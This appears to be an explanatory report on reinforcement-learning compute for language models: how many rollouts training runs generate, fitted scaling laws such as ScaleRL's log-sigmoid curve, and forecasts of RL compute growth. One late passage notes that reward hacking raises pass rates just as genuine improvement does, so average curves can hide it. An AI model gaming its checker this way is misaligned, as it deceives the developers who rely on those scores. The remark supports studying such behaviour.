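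Lambert guesses that the longer rollouts use millions of tokens each. That figure is unlikely to count only tokens the model wrote, because writing a million in 93 minutes would mean producing about 180 per second without ever pausing for a tool. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's main reasoning model, gives a maximum context (the text the model can take into account at once) of 256,000 tokens. But an agent rereads its context on every turn, so 249 turns with an average context of 50,000 tokens would add up to more than 12 million tokens read. The chips can keep most of this text in memory instead of processing it again, so reading a token takes much less compute than writing one.

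Wall-clock time can also include long waits for a free chip. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes RL for several cooperating agents, avoids this by calculating each agent's time as its output tokens divided by a fixed rate of 19 per second, plus the time its tools take to run. At the same rate, Microsoft AI's median maths rollout would contain about 8,000 tokens and its median competitive programming rollout about 39,000. These figures are only illustrative because Microsoft AI's model may generate text much faster.

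Length limits are firmer evidence of what developers plan for. Cheng and colleagues capped each maths answer at 16,384 tokens. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) allowed its coding agents 65,536 generated tokens per turn and a context of 262,144 tokens. That context limit is eight times the limit DeepSeek set for most of R1-Zero's training.

Rollouts can also get longer during a run. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit at step 8,200, the model's average response length and scores both jumped. *SWE-MILE* (2026) tracked software engineering agents under four training setups and found longer rollouts in the middle and late stages of all four. The researchers attribute this mainly to a sampling rule that retried hard tasks more often, so these retries made up a larger share of rollouts later in training. Rollouts grew most when agents earned reward only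 for the final result, and more slowly when they also earned credit for milestones.

### Why ten times the compute may not buy ten times the rollouts

For a given amount of compute, the number of rollouts, N, falls as rollouts get longer or the model gets larger. Suppose a developer has ten times as much RL compute, but its rollouts are five times as long and its model has twice as many active parameters. Each rollout then takes ten times as much compute, and N stays the same.

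Model size affects how many rollouts a given number of GPU-hours can produce. Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about as many GPU-hours for RL as R1-Zero and R1 combined, but each token took nearly seven times as much compute as one of R1-Zero's because all 253 billion parameters were active. At the same chip speed and rollout length, Nvidia would therefore get about a seventh as many rollouts as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero and R1 together. Mixture-of-experts models need less compute per token because only some of their parameters are active. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but only 35 billion active ones, slightly fewer than R1-Zero.

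Agent tasks take more compute per rollout, even with small models. Glasseek used about 1,536 GPU-hours for 12,800 rollouts, or 7.2 GPU-minutes each. R1-Zero used about 68 GPU-seconds per rollout, although it has four times as many active parameters. At Glasseek's GPU time per rollout, R1-Zero's total GPU time would have covered about 840,000 rollouts instead of 5.3 million. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different chips, and Glasseek's 32-GPU academic run probably used its hardware less efficiently than DeepSeek did.

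Some of the extra cost comes from waiting. An agent may need to run a test suite or load a web page before it can continue, and the GPUs can sit idle unless the software gives them other work. *DeepSeek-R1* says long evaluation times had kept DeepSeek from applying large-scale RL extensively to software engineering.

Rollouts in multi-agent systems use even more compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys developers' reports on these systems. Moonshot AI reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and roughly 4,000 steps for Kimi K2.6. These are maximums for a single task, so they are a poor guide to the average rollout. The survey estimates that one rollout at K2.6's scale could use from one to several orders of magnitude more compute than a short reasoning rollout. GRPO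 multiplies that compute by the group size, and the survey considers large groups impractical for such rollouts without special engineering. Developers may therefore choose smaller groups, which would reduce the number of attempts at each task.

More efficient generation lets the same amount of compute produce more rollouts. DeepSeek sped up generation by having the model draft several tokens ahead and then check them. Nvidia generated Nemotron's rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. The Miles software sends each new turn of a conversation to a chip that already holds the earlier turns in memory, so the chip doesn't have to process them again. It also lets generation continue while other chips update the model.

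Faster generation has a limited effect when the other parts of a training step don't speed up as well. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed each part of a step with Qwen3-32B on 16 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Generation took 49% of the time, or 58% when the researchers lengthened the outputs to imitate extended reasoning. In that setup, where each update waits for the full batch of rollouts, making generation ten times faster would only roughly double the number of steps per hour. The researchers took prompt and output lengths from a record of customer traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the percentages might be quite different for agent training. The Miles paper states that generation takes most of the time in agent training, so faster generation should help more there.

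### An estimate for a frontier run

No published settings allow an exact count for a frontier model, but the compute formula gives a range. It needs four inputs.

The middle case uses 100 million H100-hours of RL compute. Grok 4 would have used a little more, 123 million, if RL took half of Epoch AI's estimated total. The low case uses about a third as much as the middle case, and the high case about three times as much.

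The middle case uses a chip speed of 5% of the 16-bit peak. R1-Zero's settings suggest about 3%, and the top of the range in Denain and Wu's appendix is 10%.

**Active parameters.** *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data AI models need, puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters but gives no source. About 3.5% of MAI-Thinking-1's parameters are active, and about 5.5% of R1-Zero's. At those proportions, a 5-trillion-parameter model would have 175 to 275 billion active parameters, so the middle case uses 200 billion.

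Four-fifths of a run's rollouts might be maths-like, at 10,000 tokens each, and one-fifth might be agent rollouts, at 200,000 tokens each. The average would then be 48,000 tokens per rollout, rounded to 50,000 in the middle case.

| Assumption | Fewest rollouts | Middle | Most rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute, in H100-hours | 30 million | 100 million | 300 million |
| Speed, as a share of 10^15 operations per second | 3% | 5% | 10% |
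| Active parameters | 300 billion | 200 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per rollout | 200,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| **Rollouts** | **7 million** | **225 million** | **7 billion** |

The outer columns differ by a factor of a thousand because each assumes that all four assumptions err in the same direction. In practice, some of the errors would probably offset each other. Treating them as independent and taking the square root of the sum of their squares on a logarithmic scale narrows the range to about 30 million to 1.3 billion rollouts. The width of that range depends largely on the chosen inputs, so it isn't a statistical confidence interval.

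The Microsoft AI chart offers a partial check on the lower end. At 1 million rollouts a day, a run would reach 30 million in a month. The chart might show only a sample, so the company may have generated more than 1 million that day. Lambert does not consider Microsoft AI to be at the frontier, and a developer with more chips could generate rollouts faster.

The middle case has about 1,000 times the GPU-hours of R1-Zero but only about 42 times the rollouts. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the number of rollouts by about 3.5. The factor depends on the mix of tasks. A developer that spent its extra compute on short maths problems would get many more rollouts, and one that trained mostly on day-long projects might get fewer than R1-Zero.

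The total number of rollouts also doesn't show the mix of tasks. In the four-to-one mix above, agent tasks make up a fifth of the rollouts (about 45 million in the middle case) but more than 80% of the tokens. Most of the rollouts counted in a whole run are therefore short answers, even if developers use most of their compute on agents.

Some developers also split the run between specialist models before training the final one. Microsoft AI trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1: one for science and maths, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. If a frontier developer divided 225 million rollouts equally among three specialists, each would learn directly from 75 million. The final model could still pick up a behaviour that only one specialist had learned.

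### Rollouts per task

Developers spread the N rollouts over many tasks, so each task gets far fewer than N attempts. The number of attempts per task equals the group size multiplied by the number of times the run uses that task.

Cheng and colleagues trained on 48,000 maths problems, so their 1.6 million rollouts average about 34 per problem, or just over two groups of 16. Phi-4-reasoning's 90 steps used 5,760 prompts. If no problem came up twice, the model attempted each one eight times.

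R1-Zero's figure is less certain because DeepSeek's numbers don't match. The company says that 10,400 steps equaled 1.6 passes through the data. The run drew 332,800 questions, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions and 26 rollouts per question. But the paper lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions in its RL data, which would mean about 67 rollouts each. DeepSeek may have used a larger collection for R1-Zero than the one it describes, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

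The essay that estimated the size of frontier models also claims that GRPO makes a model generate "hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task". It cites no source, and the maths runs above generated far fewer. With a group size of 16, a run would need to visit each problem about 60 times to reach 1,000 rollouts.

The claim is more plausible for agent tasks, because they take more work to build and developers therefore have more reason to reuse them. The Avalon-M1 team analysed 12,852 finished rollouts from the last 50 steps of training one of its models on 21 environments. Fifteen environments asked the agents to build a piece of software, such as a chess engine or a compiler, and six involved betting on sports and other events. The average was 612 rollouts per environment over the 50 steps. The real number could be higher, because the sample included at most 12 rollouts per environment per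 step, plus a small number from the largest groups of agents. An environment may also contain more than one task, particularly in the betting group, so the average per task may be lower.

The same could be true of frontier runs, whose developers do not say how many tasks they use. At 225 million rollouts, a run with 1 million tasks would average 225 attempts per task, and one with 100,000 tasks would average 2,250. The number of attempts would vary widely between tasks if the developer retried hard tasks more often, as in SWE-MILE.

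A rare behaviour's chances to earn a reward depend on how many problems it works on. A general habit, such as checking an answer before finishing, could appear in almost any rollout, so it has up to N chances. A trick that works on only one problem is limited to the rollouts for that task, perhaps 26 to 67 of the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's run.

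## What do the published curves of performance against RL compute show?

The best-documented curves rise quickly and then flatten. In the largest public experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had made about 93% of its eventual gain halfway through a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, according to the researchers' fitted curve. On charts from OpenAI and Meta, the score instead keeps rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute or training steps. The two patterns can be compatible, because a curve that eventually flattens may look straight for a long stretch in the middle.

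All of these curves plot average scores. A behaviour that appears in one rollout in a million barely changes an average, so the curves are weak evidence about rare behaviour.

### The log-sigmoid law

Researchers call a formula that predicts performance from training resources a *scaling law*. Developers have relied on such laws for pretraining since about 2020, because they can fit one to a series of small runs and use it to plan an expensive run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a law for the RL stage:

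R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the RL compute spent so far, which the study measures in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the score at that point, here the average pass rate on problems kept out of training.
- R0 is the score before RL begins.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. When C equals Cmid, the fraction becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 1).
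- B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the formula traces an S-shape, or sigmoid, which gives the law its name.

The fitted values for the study's standard recipe are A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542 GPU-hours. The paper gives no value for R0, the share of problems the model solves before RL. If R0 were 30%, the model could gain at most 31 percentage points.

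| GPU-hours | (Cmid ÷ C)^B | Share of the possible gain | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.75 | 27% | 38.3% |
| 2,542 | 1 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 57.9% |
| 16,000 | 0.03 | 97% | 60.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.0009 | 99.9% | 61.0% |

Doubling the compute from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours adds about two points, and the next 84,000 hours add less than one. The share of the possible gain does not depend on the assumed starting score.

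The law is most useful for comparing recipes. A version with larger batches has a higher ceiling (A = 0.645) but a much later midpoint (10,909 GPU-hours, with B = 1.70). If it also starts at 30%, the law predicts 53% after 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with 60% for the standard recipe. The law predicts that it will catch up at about 38,000 GPU-hours and reach 64% at 100,000. A developer who chose the better performer at 16,000 GPU-hours would therefore pick the worse recipe for a long run.

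### How the study worked

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. For most experiments they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average pass rate.

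The ScaleRL study started with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some settings became unstable in longer runs. It then combined the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe and undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each still mattered. Finally, it ran ScaleRL for up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

That longest run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, though on newer chips. If its batch size of 2,048 counts rollouts, as the 768 in the smaller runs does, its 7,400 steps generated about 15 million rollouts, or about 290 per training problem. The total is nearly three times R1-Zero's, from a model with less than a quarter of the active parameters. The hardest problems probably got more than 290 rollouts each, because ScaleRL stops using a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

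### What raised the ceiling and what only raised the speed

Several changes to the starting recipe raised the fitted ceiling, A. One was using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model round numbers slightly differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The size of each update depends on the ratio between those two probabilities, and the 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch.

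Replacing DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with CISPO or GSPO also raised the performance ceiling by a large margin. Further gains came from dropping problems that had become easy and from averaging only over groups in which rollouts got different scores. The basic recipe averages over every group in the batch.

Most of these differences in the ceiling, A, vanished when the researchers started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time. The variants then differed mainly in speed. For instance, going back from CISPO to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 when the researchers fitted the curves with a common ceiling. Some of the changes probably fix the same problem, so removing one matters little while the others remain. The 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference to the 8B model under ScaleRL, although it had helped a great deal under DAPO.

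The paper gives two accounts of what changes with the method used to coordinate generation and training. The abstract lists this choice among those that mainly affect speed, while an appendix calls it one of the few that shift the performance ceiling. In the older method, generation and training alternate, so the trainer works on rollouts from an outdated model. In PipelineRL, the method ScaleRL uses, the generators receive each new version of the model as soon as it is ready. The main text reports similar ceilings for the two methods and a large gain in speed from PipelineRL, which fits the abstract better.

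Changes to the scale of the setup gave clearer results:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | Midpoint Cmid (GPU-hours) | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, 16 rollouts per problem | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 8 rollouts per problem, same total | 0.585 | 2,542 | 2.44 |
| 32 rollouts per problem, same total | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
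| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer outputs and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it passed the 8B model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. Changing the group size while holding total rollouts fixed made little difference. The margin of error on the fitted ceiling, A, was about ±0.02 across three independent runs of ScaleRL, and the ceilings for different group sizes differ by about that much.

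The plateau is therefore specific to one model, set of problems and training recipe. It can't be used to estimate where frontier developers would stop seeing gains, because they can enlarge the model and add new tasks.

### How well early fits predicted later results

For the 100,000-GPU-hour run, the researchers fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours and extrapolated to the end. For Scout, they fitted the data up to 16,000 hours and extended the run to 45,000. For the 16,000-hour runs, they fitted the first half and predicted the second. The later scores followed the extrapolated curves closely in all three cases.

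These tests were fairly easy because the runs had made most of their gains before the fitting stopped. According to the fitted curve, the longest run had made 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. That is a rise of at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting score, and the error margin was two points. Scout had also made about 90% of its gain by the time the fitting stopped.

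The S-shaped log-sigmoid law predicted the long run's ceiling better than the main alternative, the power law that pretraining researchers usually fit. In a power law, the distance to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling of compute. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same data from the long run, it put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score, but the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500 lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74, while the log-sigmoid law's estimate was 0.645 both times.

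The law also holds only if the training recipe is stable. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing number of outputs hit the length limit before finishing. The researchers found that training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of outputs were cut off this way. A developer could not predict such a collapse from the formula.

Even a stable curve on held-out problems may not predict performance on other tests. Runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out Polaris problems was still rising.

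### The log-linear law

A simpler formula leaves out the ceiling:

R(C) = Rref + b × log10(C ÷ Cref)

Rref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the law is a straight line.

OpenAI's charts first drew attention to the pattern. When the company introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed accuracy on the AIME maths competition rising steadily against training compute on a logarithmic scale. A later chart of o1 and o3 extended the trend. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, inferred from these charts that further gains would need steeply rising amounts of RL compute. The charts are now mostly of historical interest, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and so cannot keep rising in a straight line.

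The middle of an S-curve also looks log-linear. With the standard ScaleRL values and the assumed 30% start, the curve rises at 34 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, but at fewer than four points by 16,000 GPU-hours. A straight line through the midpoint with the midpoint's slope would predict a pass rate of 80% at 25,420 hours, where the S-curve gives 61%. A log-linear chart may therefore mean that the ceiling is far away, or only that the run stopped before the curve flattened.

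A curve as steep as ScaleRL's goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain within a tenfold increase in compute, but the o1 and o3 points on OpenAI's chart span a factor of about 10,000. A single S-curve could cover that range only if B were about 0.5, a quarter of its value in the ScaleRL fits. More likely, OpenAI changed its tasks and methods between versions, which raised the ceiling. A line through those points would then describe the progress of a research programme, and would not predict what one recipe gains from more compute.

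Meta published comparable curves in April 2026 for Muse Spark, its first model after Llama 4. They show *Pass@1*, the fraction of problems solved in a single attempt, and *Pass@16*, the fraction solved at least once in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues describe log-linear gains in training scores as RL steps increase. A model can improve on its training tasks partly by memorising them, so these scores are weaker evidence of general ability than held-out scores.

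The horizontal axis of Meta's curves shows training steps instead of compute, and later steps use more compute if rollouts lengthen during the run. In that case, a straight line against the logarithm of steps stays straight against the logarithm of compute only if compute grows as a fixed power of the step count, and its slope still changes. Placing Meta's curves on the same axis as ScaleRL's requires knowing the compute used per step.

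### Extrapolating to twice the compute

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws in 2026 on runs separate from the original fits. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on maths problems alone in one run, and on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted both formulas to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute and raised the total from about 1.6 million rollouts to 2.9 million.

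Up to step 200, the log-linear law and the S-curve were almost indistinguishable, and each explained more than 99% of the variation on average. They then diverged. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law's straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, so the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. The S-curve fit the mixed run better on two sets of maths problems, the planning benchmark ACPBench and the overall average.

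The accuracy of the predictions also depended on the subject. Maths scores followed the fitted curves out to twice the compute. Coding and planning scores strayed further, and individual benchmarks were less steady than their average. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves only to problems of the kind used in training, where the smoothest behaviour would be expected. They also trained one model on maths and code together, and both held-out curves followed the fits. There is much less evidence for forecasting how RL on maths will affect other skills.

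Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Once the quality of execution stops changing, training only shifts probability towards strategies that work. Progress is then slow when working strategies are rare, fastest when success and failure are about equally common, and slow again when nearly every attempt succeeds. This matches the arithmetic of GRPO, where a group of attempts split evenly between success and failure changes the language model more than a group with a single success.

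The proof assumes one training prompt and shows only that each formula approximates the true path over a limited range. The error stays below 1% when the probability of choosing a working strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points over the fitted range. Because this holds for both formulas, the theory gives no reason to prefer one, and it offers little support for long extrapolations.

### Do all RL environments follow such laws?

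Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied the question outside language models in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained small game-playing networks from scratch on Starpilot and Craftax, two games with program-generated levels. Much of their paper supports the idea of scaling laws. They fitted formulas for the best model size, learning rate and batch size on runs of up to 10^17 FLOP, and the settings these predicted for larger runs performed close to the best ones they found.

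Average points per game extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit a log-linear law even within the fitted range. The researchers therefore used a version of Elo, the rating system from chess. They tested every trained agent on the same 1,024 levels, counted the agent with more points on a level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the win rates. The best achievable rating rose by about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in compute.

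At ten times the largest budget used in the fit, the predicted ratings were off by about 6% when converted into win rates. At a hundred times that budget, the prediction was about 11% too high in both games. The matching overshoots might be the start of a plateau, which a straight line cannot represent, but two runs are too few to tell.

The argument against universal laws comes from an odd result in the game Craftax. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. The researchers suspect the game's rules caused this. Fighting enemies earns points and is easy to learn, while finding the dungeon entrance on the first level is harder and earns more. As the agents learned to find the dungeon, they stopped fighting, since they could enter it without winning any battles. Swapping one skill for another would have favoured the smaller network, which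 got more practice for the same compute, whereas adding a skill would have favoured the larger one.

Zheng and colleagues argue against scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments because such effects depend on the details of an environment. In their conclusion, they suggest only that a single universal law may not apply to all environments. The evidence supports this weaker claim, since the oddity was local and the overall trends in both games remained predictable. Language models differ because they begin RL with broad skills from pretraining, but similar swaps are still possible when developers train one model on many kinds of task.

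### One law for pretraining and RL together

The laws described so far take the pretrained model as given, so a developer can't use them to decide how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both. They used chess to keep the experiments affordable. Their models read and write only chess moves, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Pretraining used human games from the website Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to list possible continuations before choosing a move, and RL rewarded them for solving puzzles that have one correct line of play.

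The researchers ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, in 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining. Each run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps of 2,048 rollouts, or about 2 to 10 million rollouts. These counts are similar to R1-Zero's, though the models are tiny.

Their law builds on the log-linear one:

R = f(L) + g(P, T) × log10(CRL ÷ Cref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. P is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and CRL the RL compute. The function f gives the score at a fixed amount of RL compute and rises as the loss falls. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows mainly with the amount of pretraining data and slightly with model size. Better pretraining therefore raises the model's score after a given amount of RL and increases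 its gain from additional RL.

Predicting each run from the others gave a typical error of about two percentage points. Using the model's measured pretraining loss instead of an estimate reduced the error to one point.

They then used the law to find the split of compute between pretraining and RL that gives the best score for each total budget. The best RL share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for one with 680 million. The measured runs showed a similar trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, extra RL could not make up for a weak starting model, but at larger ones, more pretraining brought diminishing returns and additional compute was better used for RL.

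Shen and colleagues' 28% is a share of FLOP, and it is well below the half or more reported for Grok 4 and Cursor's Composer 1.5. If pretraining performs 2.3 times as many operations per GPU-hour as RL, as the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions imply, 28% of the FLOP is about 47% of the GPU-hours. That is close to industry practice, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

There are good reasons not to project the trend onto frontier models. The fitted budgets stop at 10^21 FLOP, and pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took about 40,000 times as much compute. The fit also predicted larger models less accurately. When the researchers hid all runs of one model size and predicted them from the other three, the error was below two points for the three smaller sizes and almost five points for the largest, the only case that required extrapolating upwards.

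The formula also favours RL at large budgets, because the contribution of pretraining through f flattens towards a ceiling while the RL term rises with the logarithm of compute without limit. Some of the predicted increase in the RL share follows from that assumption, though the measured runs show an increase too. The best split is hard to determine precisely because the predicted score barely changes over a wide range of shares near the optimum.

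Shen and colleagues present their numbers as a description of the chess setting, not as predictions for language models. They repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using 14 versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. As in chess, versions with lower loss scored higher after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. For the language model, they tested only one size and did not calculate a best RL share.

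### What an average score leaves out

Each point on the ScaleRL curves summarises 16,000 attempts, 16 at each of 1,000 problems. If a behaviour appears in one attempt in 100,000, there is an 85% chance that a given evaluation contains no example of it. The longest training run, with its 15 million rollouts, would include about 150 examples, and RL could reinforce any that scored well.

Large changes in probability can also be invisible on the curve. If the model's success rate on one hard problem climbs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it solves that problem a hundred times more often. But its expected Pass@1 on the problem rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, and its average over 1,000 problems rises by about 0.0001 percentage points.

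Pass@N detects rarer successes as N grows. Cheng and colleagues point out that it is most sensitive to problems that the model solves in about one attempt in N. Pass@16 therefore reflects success rates of around 1 in 16, and Pass@1024 reflects rates of around 1 in 1,000. A run of several million rollouts could sample behaviours far rarer than that.

In chess, the measured effect of RL depends on whether the metric is Pass@1 or Pass@16. RL raised Pass@1 in all of Shen and colleagues' runs, but for the larger models Pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised Pass@16 more. Meta's curves for Muse Spark, by contrast, show gains in both. The two results are hard to compare because Meta plotted scores on training tasks, while Shen and colleagues used separate puzzles.

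In chess, the researchers could also calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL, which showed the changes behind the average. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three choices, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. The smooth rise in Pass@1 was the net result of all three effects. Even the initially unlikely correct moves were not necessarily rare in a large run, because in the longest runs the model attempted each training puzzle about 160 times on average, enough to sample a 1-in-20 move many times.

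The curves also count whatever the checker accepts, so more reward hacking would raise the pass rate just as better code would. A behavior that had no effect on the score could spread through most of the rollouts without changing the curve. Detecting either change requires comparing the rollouts themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did when they sorted solutions from before and after RL by strategy.

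## How long can RL compute keep growing?

RL compute at the leading developers will probably grow about fourfold a year over the next year or two, roughly as fast as their total compute. The tenfold jumps of 2024 and 2025 were possible because RL started as a tiny part of training, so a developer could multiply it by ten using chips it already had. xAI and Cursor have used up that advantage, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have probably used up most of it.

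### The convergence argument

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, predicted this slowdown in May 2025. OpenAI had increased RL compute about tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the leading RL runs used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for R1, they were about 170 times smaller, and two or three more tenfold increases would close the gap. At one increase every three to five months, RL would match the largest runs by 2026. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then rising about fourfold a year.

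If RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute and pretraining compute stays fixed, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r).

| RL compute before the increase | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.09 times |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.8 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 9.2 times |

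The early steps cost almost nothing extra. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold step multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5.

Epoch AI's figure for R1 was too high, so RL would take somewhat longer to catch up. DeepSeek's own GPU-hours imply 2.5 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which means RL compute had to grow by a factor of 670 to 4,000 to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the same pace, that takes 8 to 18 months. Counting from R1's release, RL would have caught up between autumn 2025 and summer 2026.

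xAI reached that point even earlier, if "at pretraining scale" means equal compute, because it announced Grok 4 only two months after the forecast. Cursor passed the halfway mark in February 2026, although it had inherited its pretraining from another developer.

The predicted slowdown is harder to check, since no leading developer publishes its RL compute for successive models. OpenAI's recent history fits it loosely. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could still expand RL without exceeding GPT-4.5's total training compute. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The GPU count doesn't show how long the run lasted or how much of it was RL.

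Total compute is still growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had compute equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Forecasts of the company's power capacity suggest about another fourfold increase in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* databases, with updates from November 2026. Both companies' figures cover all uses of compute, including serving customers. The compute used in the largest individual training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

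### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

A developer could still put most of its new chips into RL, but whether it should depends on how much the extra compute improves the model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that the improvement is small, and that RL had seemed an efficient use of compute only because developers started out using almost none for it.

Ord began with two OpenAI charts of o1's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, the computation used in answering. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both logarithmic compute axes, but Ord judged that each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to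 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or, on this reading, 10,000 times more RL compute.

The 10,000 figure is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart. A gain of exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase would put it at about 4,300, and a gain of 36 points would put it at about 2,200.

Ord then looked for the same pattern in other results. On OpenAI's later chart of o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute, which agrees well with his estimate. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as writing more tokens does for the same gain, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 should help about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. OpenAI's comparison of the two models shows roughly this. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a coding test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.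 Ord took this as a sign that GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in RL. This is weak confirmation of the pattern, because GPT-5's RL compute is unknown and he inferred it from the pattern he was testing.

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord cites two estimates that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching the jump with RL would take a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, he calculated that this would mean replacing each GPU in xAI's cluster with five new data centres the size of that cluster and using five years of the world's electricity.

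He estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought RL at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not quite match pretraining yet but was probably close. He expected that another tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might bring one more jump in reasoning ability, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

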